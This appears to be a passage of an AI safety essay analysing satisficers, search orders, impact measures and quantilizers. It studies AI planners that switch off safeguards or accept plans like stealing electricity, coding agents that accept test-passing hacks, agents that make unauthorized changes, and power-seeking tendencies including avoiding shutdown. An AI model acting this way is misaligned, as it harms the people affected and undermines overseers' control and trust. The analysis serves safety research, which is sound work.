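Designers can change the search order without changing the threshold. In a comment on *Defining a limited satisficer*, Vaniver described a "well-behaved" satisficer, which examines plans in rising order of a measure $n(x)$ that combines effort with harm to others. If the task is to adjust the light in a room, it considers moving the curtains very early and launching a satellite to block the sun much later. It would almost certainly stop searching before it reached a mission to destroy the sun.

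### Strict order and rough order

If the order is strict, the first acceptable plan is also the mildest acceptable plan, so the satisficer solves

$$\min_x \; n(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(x) \ge t .$$

With side effects as $n$, this is the order that gave the warehouse its new lamps.

Vaniver noted that the strict version requires a proposer to know which plan is mildest, which in general means generating all the plans and sorting them. The satisficer would then lose the saving in computation that made it attractive, so Vaniver relaxed the definition to require only that plans come up in "generally" rising order.

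A rough order can still give a guarantee if its errors are small. Suppose no plan comes up before another that is milder by more than $\delta$. The mildest acceptable plan is either the one the satisficer accepts or one that comes later in the order, so the accepted plan is at most $\delta$ more extreme than the mildest acceptable one. But an order can be "generally rising" and still have one extreme plan near the front, and then there is no useful bound.

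Even a perfect order only postpones the extreme plans. If the room has to be completely dark at noon and the curtains are thin, the search continues down the list, and nothing in the definition stops it before it reaches the satellite. A well-behaved satisficer therefore also needs a limit on $n$, beyond which it gives up.

### Armstrong's limited satisficer

Armstrong's post started from how a low-impact satisficer should look to other agents. Here $S(u)$ is a satisficer with utility function $u$, and $M(v)$ is a maximizer of something else, such as the number of stamps in the world. For many goals $v$, Armstrong wanted $M(v)$ to gain little from turning $S(u)$ into a satisficer for $v$ or from trading with it. The existence of $S(u)$ should barely change how much $v$ anyone expects, and should reveal little about the future. $S(u)$ should also do little to help a maximizer of $u$, barely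 resist an agent trying to minimize $u$, and never cause large changes for small gains.

The condition about resistance rules out most ordinary satisficers. A commenter pointed out that if a minimizer makes the threshold hard to reach, a satisficer with a fixed threshold will use all its resources to stop the minimizer. Armstrong agreed that this was the behavior to avoid. He wanted the threshold to depend on how easy the goal is to achieve, as when people look at a task before deciding what would be reasonable.

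Searching the mildest plans first doesn't meet this condition either. An opponent who removes the curtains takes away the mild plans, so the satisficer moves further down its list. Unless $n$ is limited, the satisficer accepts more drastic plans the harder the opponent works.

Armstrong (2015), in *Creating a satisficer*, tried to get the properties he wanted from two maximizers with opposed interests. The designer, $M(u-v)$, tries to increase $u$ and decrease $v$. It doesn't yet know what $u$ and $v$ are, except that $u$ has an upper limit that is easy to approach, and it can only design a satisficer. The verifier, $M(\epsilon u+v)$, mainly tries to increase $v$, since $\epsilon$ is small. It sees the designer's reasoning and decides only whether to build the satisficer.

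Suppose the satisficer would change $u$ by $\Delta u$ and $v$ by $\Delta v$. The designer gains $\Delta u - \Delta v$, so it has no incentive to increase $v$. The verifier approves only if $\epsilon\,\Delta u + \Delta v \ge 0$, so $v$ can fall by at most $\epsilon\,\Delta u$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a gain of 1 in $u$, that limit is 0.01. Because the designer has to satisfy this condition without knowing $v$, Armstrong expected it to produce a satisficer that leaves nearly every goal alone.

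A commenter called jessicata doubted that this would protect people. If none of the possible goals $v$ resembles human values, a satisficer might destroy what people care about without changing the expected value of any $v$. Armstrong replied that getting rid of humanity would change the expected value of $v$, because $v$ would be easier to maximize with fewer people in the way. jessicata responded that the satisficer could hand the world to an agent that either maximizes or minimizes a randomly chosen goal, with the odds set so that almost every expected value stays the same. The outcome would very probably be bad for human values whichever goal was chosen.

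This objection seems right if the test uses only expected values. Armstrong had suggested using something closer to the worst case across the possible goals, but that wouldn't stop the lottery, which would still barely change the expected value of each goal. Giving human values a substantial probability among the goals would help, but it would require at least a rough description of those values.

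Armstrong's scheme tests whether a plan is acceptable but doesn't specify the order in which to search plans. A reply to Vaniver suggested using the same idea to order the search, by estimating how much agents who don't care about $u$ would care about a plan and keeping that as low as possible.

### What each ordering puts first

Effort is the simplest candidate for $n$, but ordering plans by effort is what left the warehouse without backup cooling and alarms. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out the tacit assumption that disturbing the world takes effort, but switching off a safeguard takes hardly any. For a capable system, the easy plans also include delegating the work. Arbital compares this to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work.

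Ordering plans by their side effects addresses the problem directly but requires a way to measure those effects. Arbital's article on *low impact* considers several measures. Counting the variables a plan affects fails because every action, even switching a transistor, slightly influences nearly everything. All plans then tie for the highest count, so the order depends on whatever breaks the ties.

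The search reaches other plans first if it measures mildness by how little the world departs from what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. An AI that cures cancer could kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged. Two AIs with the same task could each conclude that they make no difference, because the other would have done the work anyway. Under a badly chosen measure, the mildest outcome might even be one where all matter is frozen in place.

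Everyday side effects are hard to classify too. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies tasks in which reading a piece of information, which usually seems like the mildest possible step, removes an option the agent needs. For example, an auction clerk might be allowed to correct a bid only until someone opens the envelope. An agent that did all its reading before any writing would open the envelope first and lose the chance to correct the bid.

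Description length and running time are easier to measure. Levin search, a general method for solving problems whose answers are quick to check, combines the two. As Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes it, the method runs all possible programs in parallel and gives a program of $l$ bits a share $2^{-l}$ of the time. It stops at the first answer that passes the check, so it is a first-acceptable satisficer. According to *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), the first successful program is the one that minimizes

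$$l(p) + \log_2 W(p),$$

where $W(p)$ is the time needed to run program $p$ and verify its answer. One extra bit of length therefore counts as much as a doubling of the time.

This trade-off favors brute force. Suppose a 20-bit program finds an answer by trying possibilities for $2^{30}$ steps, while a 45-bit program calculates it directly in $2^{10}$. The totals are 50 and 55, so Levin search returns the brute-force program, although it takes about a million times as many steps. Hutter also points out that universal search is a program of fixed length, so a simple scheme that runs every program on a list will spend a fixed share of its time running another universal search. Similarly, the plan "search for something that works" comes early in a list of plans sorted by length.

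Running time seems to be a safer measure than description length. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) hypothesizes that, in training, a penalty on description length favors programs that do their own optimization, while a penalty on running time disfavors them, because a fast program has to rely on rules worked out beforehand. Critics have argued that even the smallest circuit for a task might do some learning internally. For a planner, running time also includes only the time taken to produce and check the plan, so a plan to start a process that runs for years can count as very quick.

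Levin search already takes ease of verification into account. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* gives each program a time limit proportional to its assumed probability of success, and that limit covers creating, running and testing the program. Suppose the warehouse planner tests its plans by trying them out. It can measure the effect of switching off the cooling and the alarms within an hour, but it needs a 30-day billing period to assess re-timed loading. The loading plan would have to be about 720 times as probable for the search to finish testing it as early.

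Searching the quickest plans to check first works much better if the test also covers harm. Those plans will then tend to have local, easily seen effects, and sprawling plans with delayed consequences will come later in the search. With a narrow test, the quickest plans to check may be the ones that affect the meter reading and little else that the test covers.

### Driving impact toward zero

Arbital argues that even with a fairly good measure of side effects, an AI that tries to minimize its impact is still optimizing as hard as it can. It will keep looking for ways to reduce the twentieth decimal place, and if the measure has even a subtle flaw, this search is likely to find it. People want the AI to get the impact "pretty low" and then stop.

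The objection applies fully to a strictly well-behaved satisficer, which is a maximizer of $-n$ over the acceptable set. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies the same kind of ranking, in which any plan that reaches a threshold on the first objective beats any plan that doesn't, and the second objective decides among those that do. The paper shows how to expand a task so that maximizing a single reward gives the same ranking. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) also notes that under strict priorities, an infinitesimal gain on the first objective outweighs a large gain on the second.

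One reply is to group plans into coarse bands, such as negligible, minor and serious side effects, with no preference within a band. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 equally likely plans are acceptable. Suppose 20 of those 100 are in the mildest band, and one of the 20 is a harmful plan that gets the lowest side-effect score because of a flaw in the measure. A strict order always returns this plan, which takes about 10 bits of selection. If the satisficer instead picks at random from the 20, it applies about 5.6 bits and returns the harmful plan one time in 20.

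So bands reduce the pressure on the measure while still excluding the 80 acceptable plans with larger measured side effects. But they can't correct a flaw in the measure that affects many plans. If the measure doesn't detect the harm in ten of the 20 remaining plans, half the accepted plans will be harmful.

The benefit also depends on the planner having no preference among plans within the band. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), a planner keeps every action within a small tolerance of the best on the first objective, then optimizes the next objective among those. If the warehouse planner did this with side effects first and savings second, a tolerance of one point would give P3, the re-timed loading, a reasonable choice. A tolerance of six points would give P5, the rewritten tenant contracts. The planner would be maximizing savings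 within the band, and a wider band would let it accept larger side effects to increase them.

### Who does the ranking

Someone or something has to estimate $n$ for each plan. If every estimate is within $e$ of the true value, the accepted plan's $n$ is at most $2e$ higher than that of the mildest acceptable plan, since the estimate may be $e$ too low for the accepted plan and $e$ too high for the mildest one.

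The most dangerous large error is underrating the harm of a plan that would pass the test, because this can move a harmful plan to the front of the search. Overrating the harm of a mild plan matters little if other mild plans are available, and errors about plans that would fail the test only waste time. Suppose each harmful plan that would pass has a 0.1% chance of being rated harmless, independently of the others. With ten such plans, the chance that at least one is rated harmless is about 1%. With 1,000, it is about 63%. The ranking therefore needs to be more accurate when a stronger proposer generates more plans, and it is safer to rank a plan by a pessimistic estimate when its effects are uncertain.

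The easiest solution is to have the AI rank its own plans. However, *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) found that in a simulated household, much of the benefit agents got from imagining the outcomes of their actions came from restating what they already knew. An agent that doesn't know a plan is harmful is therefore unlikely to find out by imagining it. The paper also warns that agents that trust optimistic simulations may cause unintended side effects, and recommends checking with the environment or a stronger model before acting.

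An agent trained to be cautious may not be cautious in new situations. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when tested on ambiguous tasks held out from training.

Telling an agent to take the mildest step first helps only partly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models had instructions to ask a question if a request was ambiguous, which is a very mild first step. On the 45 ambiguous tasks, the models changed something without asking in 38.8% of runs. On the tasks with clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included a change the user hadn't authorized.

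A stricter policy of asking for confirmation reduced unauthorized changes by 52–71% in the three models tested, but it lowered the share of tasks completed by 13–17 percentage points. Some of that loss comes from asking before every risky action.

The benchmark's designers could count unauthorized changes automatically because they had written down what the user permitted in each task. Even so, three outside annotators who reviewed a sample of changes reached no clear majority on some of them. They agreed with the automatic checker on 72 of the 78 changes for which they did reach one. A general-purpose planner would have to judge what the user permits for plans that nobody had considered in advance.

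Arbital suggests using an impact measure to show human operators a plan's large effects, sorted by size. This use is less demanding because the measure has to detect every large effect but doesn't have to separate the acceptable ones from the unacceptable. The operators can allow a cancer cure to lower the death rate and still reject a plan that freezes everything in place.

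## Searching in random order

A designer who has no reliable measure of mildness can shuffle the plans instead of sorting them. Random order favors neither extreme nor mild plans, so any guarantee can hold only on average.

### What a random order guarantees

Suppose a list contains $N$ plans, $K$ of them acceptable, and the satisficer shuffles it thoroughly before searching. Each acceptable plan is equally likely to come before the other $K-1$, so the satisficer returns each one with probability $1/K$.

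The expected number of tests follows from a similar argument. An unacceptable plan uses up a test only if it comes before all $K$ acceptable ones, which has probability $1/(K+1)$. There are $N-K$ such plans, and the accepted plan needs a test too, so the average is

$$1 + \frac{N-K}{K+1} = \frac{N+1}{K+1}.$$

In the warehouse, five of the six plans reach the 10% threshold. Their side effects are 0, 1, 8, 6 and 50, so searching in random order gives an average of 13, compared with 50 when the planner examines the plans with the largest savings first. The random search still has a one in five chance of choosing the plan that steals the neighbour's electricity.

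With a random order, lowering the threshold also makes the result milder on average, as the manager expected, whereas it changed nothing when the search started with the largest savings. At a threshold of 20%, only P5 and P6 pass, and the average rises to 28.

Most planners can't list every plan, but they may be able to draw plans one at a time from a base distribution $B$. The satisficer accepts plan $x$ on draw $k$ if the first $k-1$ plans fail and the next one is $x$. Adding up over all draws gives

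$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-B(A))^{k-1} B(x) = \frac{B(x)}{B(A)}$$

for every acceptable $x$. The accepted plan therefore follows the base distribution restricted to the acceptable set, and finding it takes $1/B(A)$ draws on average.

This leads to a limit on harm. If $h(x) \ge 0$ is the harm that plan $x$ would do, the expected harm of the accepted plan is

$$\sum_{x \in A} \frac{B(x)}{B(A)}\, h(x) \;\le\; \frac{E_B[h]}{B(A)}.$$

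Another way to see this is to count all the plans the satisficer draws. It draws $1/B(A)$ plans on average, so their expected total harm is exactly $E_B[h]/B(A)$. The accepted plan is one of them, so its expected harm can't exceed that total. A planner that tests plans by carrying them out would cause the harm of every plan it draws.

The bound is useful because nobody has to measure $h$. It also covers false accepts, since it applies regardless of which plans pass. But it holds only if harm is never negative. Suppose half the base plans prevent 10 units of damage and the other half cause 10 units. The average harm is zero, but if the test passes only the second half, every accepted plan causes 10 units of damage. Average harm under the base distribution must therefore be low without subtracting any benefits.

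### The price of blind search

The search takes $1/B(A)$ draws on average and can multiply the base distribution's expected harm by at most the same factor. The table assumes that the search tests 1,000 plans per second and that the base distribution produces a catastrophic plan once in a billion draws.

| Acceptable share | Average draws | Average time | Highest possible chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
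| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.01 seconds | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 17 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| $2^{-40}$ | 1.1 trillion | 35 years | No useful limit |

Faster computers would shorten the times but would not change the last column. Random search therefore suits tasks on which good-enough plans are fairly common. On a task that almost no ordinary plan would solve, random search is slow, and its guarantee is weak even if it succeeds.

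If the satisficer is limited to $n$ draws, it draws plan $x$ with probability at most $nB(x)$, so its expected harm is at most $n$ times that of the base distribution, however strict the threshold. This assumes that returning nothing is harmless. With a limit of 1,000 draws and an acceptable share of one in a million, the satisficer returns nothing 99.9% of the time.

### Sampling solutions by hashing

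Sometimes a program can draw at random from the acceptable plans without going through all the failures. This requires the acceptance test to be a Boolean formula, a set of logical constraints on variables that are either true or false. Chip designers have worked on this kind of sampling for years because they test circuits on random inputs that must satisfy such constraints. An ordinary solver returns whichever solution its search order reaches first, so it doesn't draw at random.

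Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2014), in *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator*, introduced a method called UniGen, which uses random hash functions to divide the solutions into small groups:

1. UniGen estimates how many solutions the formula has.
2. It adds random parity constraints. Each one takes about half of the variables at random and requires an even, or an odd, number of them to be true. This cuts the number of solutions roughly in half.
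3. When few enough solutions are left, it lists them all and picks one at random. If it can't get a group of the right size, it returns nothing.

If a formula has about a million solutions, adding 15 parity constraints would leave around 32. The solver then has to find only those 32. Because the constraints are random, each of the million solutions has roughly the same chance of being among them.

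Chakraborty and colleagues proved that UniGen returns each solution with a probability within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of uniform, for any $\epsilon$ above 1.71, and that it succeeds at least 62% of the time. They ran it with $\epsilon = 6$, which permits a sevenfold deviation, but on a formula with 16,384 solutions, four million samples looked almost exactly like those of a uniform sampler. The largest formula took about 13 minutes per sample. It had 486,193 variables, but that count overstates the difficulty because 31 of them determined all the others.

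UniGen3 is much faster than its predecessor, UniGen2. Soos, Gocht and Meel (2020), in *Tinted, Detached, and Lazy CNF-XOR Solving*, reported that UniGen3 handled 1,063 of 1,896 benchmark formulas within 5,000 seconds each, while UniGen2 handled 360. They used a looser tolerance of $\epsilon = 16$.

Other samplers give up the proof of near-uniformity for speed. Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman (2026), in *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation*, describe one that runs on a graphics processor and averages between about 30,000 and 2.6 million samples per second, depending on the set of circuits. It sets a few variables at random, works out what follows from them, and repeats this until it reaches a solution, which it keeps, or a contradiction, in which case it discards the attempt.

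Setting variables one at a time can distort the probabilities even though every choice is random. Suppose at least one of two lamps must be on. A sampler picks one lamp at random and tosses a coin to decide whether it is on. If that lamp is off, the other must be on; otherwise, a second coin toss decides the other. Both lamps are on with probability 1/4, and each of the other two solutions has probability 3/8, whereas a uniform sampler would give each solution 1/3. The error multiplies across independent pairs. With 100 pairs, each solution with exactly one lamp on in every pair comes up about 130,000 times as often as it would under uniform sampling. If one of these solutions were the catastrophic plan, the limit on harm would be wrong by the same factor.

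It is difficult to tell from a sampler's output whether it samples uniformly. In *Testing Uniform Random Samplers*, Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues (2025) ran five statistical tests on seven samplers. Only UniGen3 passed all five, and it was the second slowest. In one test, a uniform sampler would have repeated about ten solutions per formula. CMSGen, a fast sampler, averaged more than 77,000 repeats, although its median was only 32. SPUR failed four of the five tests even though its algorithm has been proved uniform. Zeyen and colleagues point out that such a proof covers the algorithm, not the program that implements it.

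These results weaken the evidence that the graphics-processor sampler samples uniformly. Nadel and colleagues checked it with a tester called Barbarik, which accepted it on all 65 formulas. But Barbarik also accepted CMSGen on all 65, and it used SPUR as its reference for uniformity in these tests.

On some tasks, near-uniform sampling makes extreme plans unlikely, as random search is supposed to. A solver that fills slots in order gave one nurse all 30 night shifts. If the hospital has ten nurses and no other constraints, there are $10^{30}$ possible rotas, and only ten of them give every night to one nurse, so a uniform sampler would pick one of those with probability $10^{-29}$.

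Hashing saves time but doesn't improve the limit on harm. If only one assignment in $2^{40}$ is acceptable, a sampler may find one in seconds, but it selects as strongly as blind search would. The method is also of little use to planners whose acceptance test is a judge or a scoring model, because nobody can write "a human judge would approve of this plan" as a formula that a solver can handle.

### What shuffling leaves unchanged

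Collecting a batch of plans from a strong proposer and shuffling them does not weaken the proposer if the plans are independent draws from its distribution $Q$. The probability of drawing $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ is $Q(x_1)Q(x_2)\cdots Q(x_n)$, which is the same in any order. The first acceptable plan follows $Q$ restricted to the acceptable set, with or without the shuffle. Iyengar's formula for batches relies on a closely related fact.

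For example, if nine in ten of a proposer's warehouse plans are P6 and the rest are P2, the satisficer will choose P6 and steal electricity nine times out of ten, however often it shuffles the plans. The limit on harm still applies with $Q$ in place of $B$, but a proposer's good scores don't justify trusting its distribution.

Shuffling matters when later plans depend on earlier ones, and it can make the outcome worse. Suppose a coding agent writes five honest solutions, of which only the fourth passes, and then five hacks, all of which pass. If the agent tests them in order and accepts the first that passes, it accepts the honest solution. With shuffling, it accepts a hack five times out of six. The agent also has to write the whole batch before the shuffle, so it produces hacks it would otherwise never have written.

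### What counts as one plan

"Each plan is equally likely" means little until someone decides what counts as a separate plan. If the warehouse's list has 24 versions of P6, one for each hour at which the theft could start, then 28 plans pass instead of five, and 24 of them are thefts. The average side effects rise from 13 to 43. If the list instead has 24 kinds of new lamp, the average falls to 2.3. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't help, because the versions differ, though only in ways that nobody cares about.

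A similar problem arises with Boolean formulas. An encoding often needs extra variables that are not part of the plan. If these can take several values for the same plan, a sampler that is equally likely to return any full solution will return that plan more often than a plan with only one full solution. Users can avoid this by specifying which variables describe the plan and sampling only over those, but they still have to decide whether to include the hour of the theft.

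A base distribution that reflects how often competent people would suggest something is less sensitive to such choices. If employees propose stealing electricity once in a million suggestions, listing more versions of the theft doesn't change its total probability, because the versions share the one in a million between them. Under a uniform distribution over descriptions, each additional version makes the theft more likely to be drawn.

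Redrawing can undo the guarantee less obviously. Suppose a manager asks for ten accepted plans and chooses a favorite. A plan can be chosen only if it comes up in at least one of the ten draws, so its probability rises by at most a factor of ten, and so does the limit on harm. Without a cap on redraws, there is no such factor. A manager who keeps redrawing until the saving reaches 20% has in effect replaced the official 10% threshold with a 20% one, which raises the average side effects to 28. Redrawing because a plan looks dangerous instead adds a check for harm. A record of every draw would let an auditor distinguish the two kinds of redrawing.

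### How random the order has to be

A uniformly random order of 100 items has about 525 bits of entropy, where one bit is the randomness of a fair coin toss. The secretary problem needs far less. Kesselheim, Kleinberg and Niazadeh proved in *Secretary Problems with Non-Uniform Arrival Order* (2015) that an employer choosing among $n$ applicants can keep a success rate close to the usual 37% when the order's entropy is proportional to only $\log\log n$. For a million applicants, $\log_2\log_2 n$ is about 4.3, though the theorem leaves out a constant factor. If the entropy grows more slowly than $\log\log n$, no rule can guarantee a fixed chance of success as $n$ increases.

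In the orders they used, any small group of $k$ applicants is about equally likely to appear in each of its $k!$ possible arrangements. Groups of two are not enough, because an employer who tosses a coin between one fixed order and its reverse makes both arrangements of every pair equally likely but gets no useful guarantee. Groups of three are enough to guarantee some fixed chance of success, and larger groups bring it closer to 37%. *Online Sampling and Decision Making with Low Entropy* (2021) improved the results for employers who hire several people.

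Using such an order for a satisficer would be a mistake. The secretary rule depends on relative order within small groups, since it succeeds when the best applicant and a few close rivals arrive in a favorable arrangement. A safe random search instead needs each harmful plan to have only a small chance of coming before *all* the other acceptable plans.

Choosing among only a few possible orders can't provide that. If the satisficer chooses among 100 orders, it can return at most 100 different plans, and at least one of them has a probability of 1% or more. With a million acceptable plans, a uniformly random order would have given that plan one chance in a million. In the secretary problem, the guarantee holds even if an adversary assigns the applicants' values knowing how the order will be drawn. An adversary who could assign harm to plans in the same way would put it all in the most probable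 plan.

For a search to return each of $K$ acceptable plans with equal probability, its order needs at least $\log_2 K$ bits of entropy, or about 20 bits for a million plans. Less random orders don't always suffice even in online selection. Kesselheim and colleagues found that a standard algorithm for matching items in pairs loses its guarantee under these weaker orders. Random bits take little compute to generate, so a designer has little reason to use fewer.

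Starting at a random point in the list is a common shortcut with a similar flaw. Suppose the warehouse planner does this and works forward, returning to the top if necessary. P1 fails, so if it comes just before P6, the planner picks P6 whenever it starts at either one. P6 is then twice as likely to be chosen as any other acceptable plan.

### A fixed threshold or a fixed fraction

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is the best-known safety design based on random choice. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, describes it as choosing at random from the top $n$% of a distribution of actions, ranked by expected utility. The distribution might reflect how likely a human is to take each action. Taylor showed that choosing from the top 10% causes, on average, at most ten times as much harm as sampling from the whole distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times as much.

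The same factors apply to a satisficer that draws from $B$, because it is nearly identical to a quantilizer on any single task. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the quantilizer's cutoff as the lowest score that at most a fraction $q$ of the base distribution exceeds. Apart from ties at the cutoff, a quantilizer is a random-order satisficer whose threshold lets through exactly that fraction. In the warehouse, choosing from the top third of the six plans means choosing between P5 and P6, just as a 20% threshold does.

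A satisficer and a quantilizer differ when tasks vary. The satisficer's threshold stays fixed and the fraction of plans that meet it changes, whereas the quantilizer's fraction stays fixed and its threshold changes. The table compares a satisficer with a quantilizer that uses the top 10% of plans.

| Share of base plans that reach the threshold | Satisficer's harm factor | Quantilizer's harm factor | Chance that the quantilizer's plan reaches the threshold |
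|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |

The satisficer is milder than the quantilizer on easy tasks, because it doesn't select for anything beyond what the task requires. On hard tasks it keeps selecting until it succeeds, so its guarantee weakens as the task gets harder. The quantilizer keeps its guarantee on hard tasks but usually falls short of the threshold. A satisficer limited to ten draws has a harm factor that never exceeds ten and is lower on easy tasks, so it has both a fixed guarantee and the satisficer's mildness on easy tasks.

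MIRI also reports that no strategy with the same limit on cost can achieve higher expected utility than quantilizing.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows how the threshold itself affects a random choice. It considers an agent that picks at random among the states whose observed reward is at least $\delta$. In some states the reward signal is corrupt, and the true reward may be zero. If $m$ states are corrupt and $M$ states pass, the average true reward is at least

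$$\left(1 - \frac{m}{M}\right)\delta .$$

Suppose there are 10,000 states, with observed rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 100 are corrupt. A threshold of 0.5 guarantees an average true reward of 0.49, and a threshold of 0.9 guarantees 0.81. At 0.99, only 100 states pass, all of which may be corrupt, so the guarantee drops to zero. A maximizer has no guarantee either. The best threshold here is 0.9, but finding it requires an estimate of how many states are corrupt. The guarantee is also much weaker in environments where the agent can't stay in high-reward states for long.

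Random choice from a trusted distribution partly answers Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer. Becoming a maximizer may well meet the satisficer's threshold, but as MIRI notes, a quantilizer avoids this plan if it is very unlikely under the base distribution. The same holds for a satisficer that searches in random order. If people would propose building a maximizer once in a billion suggestions, and one suggestion in ten passes the threshold, the satisficer would choose to build one at most once in 100 million tasks.

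The guarantee weakens when the agent makes many choices in a row, and MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers do badly. If an agent chooses ten steps separately, and each dangerous step can be up to ten times as likely as under the base distribution, a dangerous sequence can become $10^{10}$ times as likely. Drawing and testing the ten steps as a single plan would avoid this multiplication, but acceptable complete plans are usually much rarer than acceptable steps. MIRI also identifies the choice of base distribution as a weak point, and random-order satisficers have the same weakness.

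One criticism of quantilizers is that choosing from a small top fraction is nearly the same as perfect optimization under a limit on description length. If the base distribution favors short descriptions, as it would if it drew random computer programs, the best plan with an $n$-bit description has a probability of roughly $2^{-n}$. A quantilizer that chooses from a top fraction slightly smaller than $2^{-n}$ must therefore score at least as well as that plan. Conversely, if a pseudo-random generator produces a numbered list of plans, one of the first $2^n$ or so will probably be in the top $2^{-n}$ fraction, and writing down its number takes only about $n$ bits. An optimizer limited to short descriptions can therefore choose a plan as good as the quantilizer's.

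This argument is about scores, though, while quantilizers are meant to limit harm. An optimizer that picks the best of $2^n$ drafts from a trusted distribution also makes any given plan at most $2^n$ times as likely, so it has the same limit on harm as the quantilizer. The danger comes from drawing drafts from a source nobody has reason to trust, such as the set of all short programs. The criticism is right about very small fractions. At $n = 40$, the optimizer chooses among about a trillion drafts, and neither procedure offers much protection. At $n = 3$, it chooses among only eight, which is mild optimization.

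### Random choice and open options

Even a fair random choice among acceptable outcomes can have a systematic tendency. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. The paper's satisficer chooses uniformly among the outcomes whose utility is at least 3. The table shows the result of each way of assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes.

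| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Satisficer's chance of surviving | Maximizer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 50% | Dies |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 50% | Dies |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 50% | Survives |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 50% | Survives |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% | Survives |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100% | Survives |

The satisficer favors survival in two cases, is indifferent in four, and never favors death. According to the paper's caption, every decision rule shown strictly favors survival in two-thirds of the cases, which is true of the maximizer but not of this satisficer. Averaged over the six cases, the maximizer and the satisficer both survive two-thirds of the time, because two of the three outcomes require staying alive.

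Lowering the threshold doesn't remove the tendency. At a threshold of 0, all three outcomes pass, and the satisficer survives with probability 2/3 in all six cases. If going right led to 500 outcomes instead of two, the satisficer would survive with probability 500/501.

Turner and Tadepalli proved a general version. Suppose that swapping outcomes can turn a smaller set of outcomes into each of $n$ parts of a larger set. Then at least $n$ times as many ways of reassigning the utilities favor the larger set as favor the smaller. This holds for maximizers, minimizers, satisficers that choose uniformly, and quantilizers with a uniform base distribution.

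This tendency is harmless in Pac-Man, but an AI system might keep the most outcomes available by avoiding being switched off or by acquiring resources that are useful for many purposes. A system that chooses an outcome at random still acts purposefully to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A satisficer that picks a distant outcome has to keep operating long enough to reach it.

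The theorem counts all reassignments of utilities equally, including many that no designer would choose, and it doesn't establish that any particular system will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this and add that the result doesn't apply to a system whose choices can't be redirected by changing its goals.

It also depends on treating every outcome alike, so it too is a consequence of how someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose being switched off takes the ghost's place in the table, and a trusted base distribution gives it a probability of 80% and the other two outcomes 10% each. If being switched off and one other outcome meet the threshold, the satisficer accepts being switched off eight times out of nine instead of half the time. The satisficer never chooses being switched off if that outcome falls below the threshold, whatever the base distribution.
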